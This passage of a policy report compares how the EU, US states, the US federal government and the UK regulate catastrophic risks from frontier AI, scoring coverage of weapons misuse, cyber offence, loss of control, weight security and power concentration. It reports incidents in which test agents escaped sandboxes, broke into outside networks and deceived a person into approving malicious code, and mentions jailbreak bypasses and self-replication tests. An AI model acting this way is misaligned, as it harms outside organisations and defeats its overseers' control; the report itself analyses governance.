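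On 29 August, within a month of gaining its new powers, the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. In the first, the Office asked developers about the security of their models, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The second concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If a company's answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model itself.

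In October the Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had attacked outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the investigation. According to *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, an OpenAI model used an unknown software flaw to get internet access and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic's models entered the networks of three organisations, and one of the models invented an online identity to get a person to approve malicious code, the same article reported. It added that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary explanations insufficient. By mid-October the Office had announced neither a breach of the rules nor a fine.

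Some lawyers dispute that the Act applies to these incidents, arguing that it covers only models already on the market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach.

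Article 55 gives the Commission some support because it covers risks that stem from development. But its duties fall on companies as providers of particular models, and a model that nobody has offered for sale may not yet legally have a provider. Even under the official's broad reading, the Act would apply only after an escape. A duty to prevent the escape would then come mainly from the code, which both companies have signed and which commits them to manage risk during development.

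Cyber offence has dominated enforcement so far. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that present risks were mainly in cybersecurity and that biological weapons were a more serious worry for the future. She also suggested that industry warnings of human extinction could be part of companies' marketing. However, the incidents under investigation raise questions of control as well as hacking.

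The AI Office may also lack the staff for several inquiries of this kind. In 2025 the code's chairs recommended 100 people for the Office's safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. They pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute had recruited leading technical experts by paying more and hiring faster, even though it had no regulation to enforce. The Omnibus now requires "adequate resources" for the Office but doesn't specify a number of staff.

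### A product-safety law with catastrophic risks added

There is a good case that the AI Act is mainly a law about product safety and fundamental rights, despite a few technical pages on rogue models. The Act mostly treats AI systems as products that companies must make safe before they sell them, and even the code's safety chapter lists improving the internal market as its first objective. In *Risk without borders*, the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, tested the Act against malicious uses of AI and found its coverage uneven.

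The contents of the code are difficult to fit into that description, however, because ordinary product rules don't require a manufacturer to assess whether its product might collude with other products or pretend to fail a test. The objection is also weaker in practice after the Omnibus, because the Commission can already enforce the systemic-risk rules, while many of the high-risk product rules have been postponed.

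The sceptic is right about what triggers the duties. A law built around products does not easily cover models that a company uses only internally, as in the misalignment cycle. The code helps a little, since signatories must tell the AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the report is due when the model goes on the market, so a company that kept its best model for internal research could argue that it owed no report on it.

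### Coverage levels

| Risk | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | 3 | Article 55 duties, read with Recital 110; specified risk in the code |
| Cyber offence | 3 | Article 55 duties, read with Recital 110; specified risk in the code |
| Loss of control | 3 | Article 55 duties, read with Recital 110; specified risk in the code |
| Weight security | 3 | Cybersecurity duty in Article 55; Security Goal in the code |
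| Power concentration | 1 | Example in the code's wider list |

Weight security has the firmest legal basis of the five because Article 55 itself requires cybersecurity. Level 3 for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control depends on reading the general duty to assess systemic risk together with the recital. This reading is weakest for loss of control before release, the point in dispute over the 2026 incidents.

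Power concentration gets a 1 because neither Article 55 nor Recital 110 names the risk, and a signatory can dismiss it after brief consideration. The Act also exempts national-security uses, so it would not cover some of the state agencies best placed to use AI to seize power. The score could arguably be higher, since the Act requires providers to assess harm to "society as a whole", which a seizure of power would plainly cause.

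## California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have enacted laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect a year later. All three define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. Their definition is much narrower than the EU's concept of systemic risk and gives more weight to what a model does by itself.

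### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model must contribute materially to the harm. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the incident must also involve a model doing one of the following:

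- giving expert-level help to create or release a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Only the first of these is about a person using a model as a tool. The other two concern the model's own conduct, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that regimes address misuse but seldom misalignment. However, they apply whatever the reason for that conduct, so they also cover some misuse. If a criminal told an agent to extort money from hospitals and then left it to work alone, the agent's conduct would fit the second item even though it was doing what its user wanted.

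The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up slowly. A model that committed millions of small frauds could do more than $1 billion of damage without any one fraud coming close to the threshold.

The act also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. Information available only from a rival's chatbot does not qualify. The act excludes lawful activity of the federal government, as well as harm involving other software if the model did not contribute materially. It does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

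### Three test incidents

If a criminal gang used a model to shut down hospital computers and 60 patients died, the attack would probably fall outside the definition if a gang member chose the targets and approved each step. The deaths exceed the threshold, but the second item does not apply because a human supervised the attack. Nobody made a weapon, and the model obeyed its user. The user evaded the developer's control, though a lawyer could argue that a model tricked past its safeguards has evaded it too. The same deaths would probably count if the gang had started the agent and left it unsupervised.

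This gap may matter less for testing than for reporting. A developer that tests whether its model can attack a network without human help will also learn a lot about how much the model could help a human attacker.

In a second incident, thieves copy the weights of an unreleased model, run it on their own computers and use its advice to make a pathogen that kills 100 people. This fits the first item if the advice was expert-level and not available elsewhere. The word "storage" shows that a developer can contribute to a catastrophe by failing to protect a model it never released.

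The reporting rules work less well here, because a theft of weights becomes reportable only when it results in death or bodily injury. If the developer noticed the theft in March and the thieves released the pathogen in June, the act would not require a report until June. The act sets a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death, but the deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

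Finally, suppose that state officials use a model to identify their opponents, read their messages and find pretexts for disqualifying them from an election. The definition does not cover this, because nobody dies, no property is lost and the officials direct the model throughout. It would not cover even a violent seizure of power if people gave the orders and the model neither helped with a CBRN weapon nor escaped control.

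### What developers must do

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model above the act's compute threshold. These developers must all report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. "Large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue including affiliates exceeds $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would break the law but not face a fine under it.

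It is unclear how many companies the act covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, counted only three models above the threshold in May 2026, made by xAI and OpenAI. That count is probably too low because it relies on outside estimates of training compute, while the statute also includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

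Weight security is one of ten subjects the framework must address. A large developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by outsiders or its own staff. Unlike the EU's code, the act does not specify which attackers the developer must be able to keep out, so a company that described modest precautions and followed them would comply.

The framework must also explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of these risks. The summaries give California at least one way it could learn of a misalignment cycle inside a company. This is an advantage over the EU's rules, under which the main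 report is due only when a model goes on the market.

Critical safety incidents include weight theft or tampering that leads to injury or death, loss of control that leads to injury or death, and any harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The remaining kind, a model deceiving its developer, doesn't require harm. For example, a developer could have to report a model that falsified its activity logs during ordinary work if this behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

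The act's whistleblower chapter has a slightly wider definition, which includes weight theft that only damages property. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it does not change what companies must report.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 is the successor to SB 1047, a much stronger bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a legislative staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the two bills.

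| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down completely | No requirement |
| Release | No release if the model poses an unreasonable risk | Developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
| Outside checks | Compulsory audits | Developer discloses its use of outside evaluators |
| Computing providers | Must check whether customers intend to train a covered model | No duty |
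| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so even a first penalty could have exceeded $10 million.

Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in their June 2025 report they emphasised transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

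SB 53 does little to address Newsom's first objection. It keeps the compute threshold and adds a revenue test for the main duties, so those duties apply to even fewer companies. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations made a similar complaint about SB 53, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. They have a point, and biological design tools are an even clearer omission, because the act covers only general-purpose models.

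Legislators weakened SB 53 further in the last weeks before it passed. They removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. They also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which explains the bill's odd treatment of the theft of model weights. According to the committee's analysis, the changes addressed opponents' concerns, while Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes them to lobbying by the technology industry.

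CSIS compared state bills and found that the new bill, SB 53, was the first of them to include loss of control. But SB 1047 defined catastrophe more broadly, with a threshold of $500 million in damage and a category for grave harm to public safety and security. That category might have covered the gang's attack on the hospitals.

### Disclosure or mitigation

Critics say SB 53 requires companies to describe their precautions but not to take any. According to the committee's analysis, developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. CSIS gives the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic chose to give it only to selected organisations, but no authority could have compelled the company to hold it back. Under SB 53, another developer could release a similar model if it published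 the required documents and followed its own framework.

Anthropic supported the bill and defended its approach in a letter to the committee. The company argued that most leading developers already published safety frameworks, but that competition could tempt them to cut back. It said a legal duty would hold them all to their commitments without the prescriptive technical mandates that it considered a flaw in SB 1047.

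SB 53 does somewhat more than require disclosure. A large developer must "implement" and "comply with" its own framework, so if it promises to delay a dangerous model's release and then breaks the promise, California's Attorney General can sue. But the company decides what to promise, and it can weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Holding companies to their existing practices is enough only if those practices are good. CSIS cites SaferAI's ratings of developers' risk management, in which the best company scored only 34%. A law that holds companies to such practices may prevent backsliding, but it does not set an adequate minimum, so the critics have the better argument on this point.

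### The first year

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Wiener considered the omission a mistake. The act's definitions help explain why it did not apply. The agents acted without permission, but no deaths or injuries were reported, and nothing suggests that the damage approached $1 billion. The deception clause concerns a model that deceives its own developer, whereas the main victim here was another company.

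This gap is serious because such an incident could alert the state to the risk of a worse one. In August OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the act, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It proposed that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could bypass another company's security and expose confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around internal security controls.

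No penalty or incident report under SB 53 appears to have become public by November 2026. The lack of public reports is weak evidence about what companies have reported, because the act exempts incident reports from public-records requests. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary of the reports until 1 January 2027. The state's Department of Technology must also advise by that date on whether to change the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the act will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

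### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a stronger RAISE Act, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An early version would also have barred developers from deploying high-risk models. Amendments in 2026 replaced the text with one based closely on California's SB 53. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same thresholds, the same three kinds of model behaviour and the same exclusions as SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* likewise concludes that the two laws share a definition and require identical frameworks.

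Although the amendments weakened RAISE in other respects, they added loss of control to the risks it covers, according to CSIS. At about the same time, New York gave up its power to stop a dangerous release.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted as SB 315, also repeats the definition. The three laws differ mainly in how they check compliance.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
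|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Independent audit | No | No | Annual |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
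| Maximum penalty for main violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's office can make whatever rules it needs to implement the act. It can require more reporting, such as information about what happened after an incident, without a new statute. SB 53 gives no California agency such broad power, and lets the Office of Emergency Services make regulations only to recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. Large developers will pay for the New York office's work.

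Neither California nor New York has an equivalent to Illinois's annual audit, as Latham & Watkins points out in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. Auditors will see unredacted documents and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, including the duty to follow its own framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

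An audit of this kind could expose a company that claims to run safety tests but doesn't. It is less useful against a company that carefully follows a poor framework, because the auditor checks compliance, not whether a model is safe.

More states may copy California, as Illinois did. CSIS suggests that SB 53 became a benchmark for later bills, and a pending Massachusetts bill takes much the same approach. Capitol News Illinois reported that when Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to. A federal law could pre-empt all three state acts.

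### Coverage levels

The three states receive the same scores. New York and Illinois count as having binding duties because their laws are already enacted.

| Risk | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | 3 | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons |
| Cyber offence | 3 | Cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | 3 | Evasion of control; incident reports; risks from internal use |
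| Weight security | 3 | Framework duty to protect unreleased weights |
| Power concentration | 0 | Not named |

The loss-of-control score has a firmer basis in the text than the EU's because the risk is named in the operative clauses rather than in a recital.

The cyber offence score is the most debatable. For attacks that a person directs, New York and Illinois would get a 0, and California would get only a 1, because its legislative findings mention AI-enabled hacking.

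Power concentration gets a 0. California's legislators had read a warning, quoted in the committee's analysis of SB 53, that people in control of powerful AI systems may use them to suppress dissent and spread propaganda. But the act does not address this risk, and a staff analysis is neither law nor official guidance.

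## The United States federal government

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring developers to manage catastrophic risks from frontier models. Presidents have instead used executive orders, voluntary agreements and export controls, which they can introduce or withdraw without a vote in Congress. Federal coverage has therefore changed quickly and was stronger in 2024 than it is now.

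### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI, in October 2023. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gave three examples of such tasks:

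- making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use CBRN weapons;
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, in support of powerful cyberattacks;
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

Loss of control was thus part of a federal definition almost two years before California enacted SB 53.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. Developers of these models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs and the results of their adversarial tests. They also had to report who owned and held the weights, and their measures to protect them. A company with poor security could comply by describing it accurately, which would at least have made the government aware of the problem.

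Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The lower threshold could cover biological design tools, which the EU's systemic-risk rules and the state acts leave out.

On the coverage scale, the order would have scored a 3 for every risk except power concentration, which it addressed only as a matter of market competition. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

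### The Action Plan and CAISI

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan lists cyberattacks and CBRN weapons among the new national security risks that the most powerful models may pose. It also recommends that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their customers, which could stop an attacker at the laboratory stage regardless of which model helped with the design.

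The plan addresses loss of control only indirectly. It recommends research on interpretability, which studies how models produce their outputs, and on methods for controlling AI systems, on the grounds that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. In protecting model weights, it focuses on foreign adversaries. The law firm Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) lists export controls, protection of intellectual property and national security screening as the plan's main tools against them.

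The plan assigns the testing of models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department institute that has since been renamed again. When the department set up CAISI in June 2025, it told the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI also examines foreign models for security weaknesses and hidden malicious behaviour.

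CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from a user's task. Both results concern people making a model misbehave, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would evade its own developer.

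CAISI cannot make a developer submit a model or delay its release. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask which evaluations CAISI now runs and whether changes in its leadership and staff have reduced its capacity and independence.

### Voluntary review and the White House Accord

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that brought back government review of advanced models before release, but made it voluntary. Developers can choose to submit what the order calls "covered frontier models", according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The order also sets up a clearinghouse for cybersecurity information and directs agencies to improve their own defences. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes the review as a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations. The order addresses the security of model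 weights at most by implication, through a general aim of protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026).

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the broader White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies agreed to monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and deployment, in a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The passage mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and says that models must not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Each company also promised an internal team to check these controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee.

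Two weeks earlier, Trump had called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", as reported in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* The accord shows that an administration can dismiss talk of extinction and still ask companies to watch for misaligned models. However, the accord the president signed requires very little of those companies. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

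According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring alignment by the end of 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, though missing either deadline would not break any law.

### Export controls on weights and models

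Among federal tools, export controls come closest to protecting model weights. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls on chips to cover the weights of the most advanced models. Companies would have needed a licence to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for some firms based in allied countries.

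The rule hardly took effect. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) recounts. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the administration's policy as non-enforcement. Even if enforced, the rule would have protected model weights only partly, because licence requirements do not stop theft. Its main security benefit would have been to keep companies from storing their best weights in foreign data centres that the US government did not trust.

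On 12 June 2026 Commerce used export law to restrict two Anthropic models that were already on sale, Mythos and Fable. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. The requirement applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

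Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will obtain an item.

The risk cited was cyber offence. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which let users get help with finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses in its safeguards were minor and common to other models, Just Security reported. Users could exploit these weaknesses through an ordinary account, without stealing any weights. To prevent misuse of a model that stayed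 on its developer's servers, Commerce was therefore using a tool it had previously applied to weights.

The legal argument for this was weak. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

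Commerce exempted selected partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June and withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). For 18 days, the requirement had an effect similar to an order to withhold Mythos, although CSIS had argued that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to hold the model back in April. Commerce imposed it through a private letter to one company, which gives other developers no standard to meet. Just Security notes that some observers suspected the government of singling Anthropic out after an earlier dispute with the Department of War.

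### Five proposals in Congress

Legislators and one developer have proposed firmer rules, and most of the proposals became public after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. None had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Main risks named | Main power or duty |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, weight theft | Audits, and emergency orders to suspend a model |
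| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control, defined as misalignment | Ability to shut models down, and federal orders to do so |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | AI agents that act without permission | Federal guidelines |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Loss of control, unauthorised access to systems | Ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development |
| Anthropic's draft | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, escape from control | Court order to halt a model |

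All five name loss of control or something close to it, but only the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft treat biological weapons as a main concern. This is the opposite of what the common claim about misuse and misalignment would lead one to expect.

**FRONTIER Act.** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July. Its definition of catastrophic risk follows California's SB 53 but adds "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons that a model might help someone develop or release. The bill would therefore cover some attacks in which a person directs every step, such as the criminal gang's attack on hospitals, which SB 53 probably misses.

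The bill also corrects California's odd treatment of weight theft. Unauthorised access to weights would be a critical safety incident even if nobody had yet been hurt, and so would any loss of control. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether an agent that briefly ignored an instruction had caused an incident.

The heaviest duties would fall on developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. Federally licensed independent organisations would judge whether these companies had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. An assessor might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, and there is no agreed way to do that. The Secretary of Commerce could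 also suspend a model's development or internal use if a catastrophic risk were imminent, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power could interrupt a misalignment cycle inside a company if someone detected it in time.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on the same day. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a model pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". This is close to the usual definition of misalignment, and is broad enough that it could arguably cover a chatbot that had learned to flatter its users.

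Developers would have to report covered incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a shutdown. A company that defied the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Covered incidents would include a model obtaining its own weights without permission, but not a person stealing them.

The bill applies to companies that offer their systems to others and excludes anything that happens in structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The testing exclusion makes sense while a model stays in its sandbox, where developers should be free to provoke bad behaviour, but much less sense once the model has broken into someone else's computers.

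The **Stop Rogue AI Act**, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced in September, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines on how organisations should find, track and monitor the AI agents they use. The bill would create soft law aimed mostly at users, and by itself it would score 1 on the coverage scale.

**Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.** Crowell & Moring report that this bill, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency could protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. If meeting any one criterion were enough, the ban could apply to existing models.

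The sponsors' summary, which WLRN quotes, also mentions AI capable of "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The danger described is an AI system that dominates people, which is a different problem from power concentration, such as a president using an obedient model to stay in office.

Anthropic sent members of Congress its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above the thresholds in SB 53. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

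Even then, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model. In June the department had stopped two of Anthropic's models with a letter, so the company has an interest in this safeguard. A judge would still be a reasonable check on a power that an administration could use to punish a developer it disliked. The drawback is delay, which could matter a great deal if a model were already copying itself to outside computers.

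### Pre-emption

A federal law could pre-empt, or override, the state acts that contain the country's only binding duties of this kind. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes how Trump then tried other ways to block these laws. In December 2025, he issued Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.

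An executive order can't repeal a state law, but White House pressure can help stop one from passing. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from large developers. A Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, and it then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

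As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. This might be a tolerable exchange for catastrophic risk, since the federal duties would be stronger than California's in several respects, but it would also prevent states from acting first when new dangers appeared. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version under which more protective state laws would survive, though she had not released the text by the end of the month. The new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

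### After the elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors must introduce them again. Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before then, but in late November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee.

Trump can veto any bill the new Congress passes. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, calculates that overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, and he doubts that a strong bill could win that many votes. He thinks the annual defence authorisation act is a more promising route because presidents find it hard to veto. He also thinks both parties might support a duty to protect model weights, since China could already be stealing them, although he offers no evidence that it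 is.

By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the 2027 defence act and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The main AI additions under negotiation on 1 December concerned chips. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, as well as remote access to them. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions.

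A separate Senate bill comes closer to addressing catastrophic risks. It would have the Defense Department set reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Contract terms could bind most leading American developers without a general AI law, because so many of them want to sell to the department.

### Coverage levels

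The scores below are for federal measures in effect in early December 2026, so they exclude pending bills and the state acts.

| Risk | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | 2 | CAISI's voluntary testing |
| Cyber offence | 2 | CAISI's voluntary testing; review under the June 2026 order |
| Loss of control | 1 | Alignment monitoring in the White House Accord |
| Weight security | 1 | General aims on theft by adversaries |
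| Power concentration | 0 | Not named |

Cyber offence doesn't score a 3 for the June restrictions because Commerce withdrew them, and they never required developers in general to assess or reduce the risk. The score for loss of control would rise to 2 if CAISI regularly tested whether models evade oversight.

Weight security is the hardest to score. The January 2025 rule imposed a binding duty, but Commerce does not enforce it, and the rule dealt more with exports than with theft. General hacking and trade secret laws also apply to anyone who steals weights.

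## The United Kingdom

No British law requires developers to assess or reduce catastrophic risks from frontier models, but the government runs the AI Security Institute, one of the world's largest public bodies for testing them. The institute studies biological and chemical misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The government founded the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The chairs of the EU's code recommended a staff of about that size for the AI Office's safety unit.

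### What the institute studies

The AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after their release. Its staff try to get models to give dangerous help with chemical and biological weapons. The Star reported that they had persuaded models to share instructions for making such weapons, and had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These results show that safeguards can fail, but they don't show that a novice could build a working weapon. Outsiders can't fully check the work because the institute considers some of its methods and aims too sensitive to publish.

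The AI Security Institute has a safeguards team, which examines how well developers' protections prevent misuse, and two teams, control and alignment, which work to counter loss of control. Alignment researchers study how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend, while control researchers look for ways to oversee a model that may not be aligned. The claim that regimes address misuse but seldom misalignment therefore poorly describes what British officials study, though it may be accurate about British law.

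To measure the risk of losing control, the institute gives models tasks that they would have to master before they could escape oversight. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts these into three groups:

- precursor skills, which a model would need before it had more dangerous abilities;
- simplified AI research and development, which bears on whether models could speed up the building of their successors;
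- simplified self-replication, in which a model tries to spread copies of itself to other computers.

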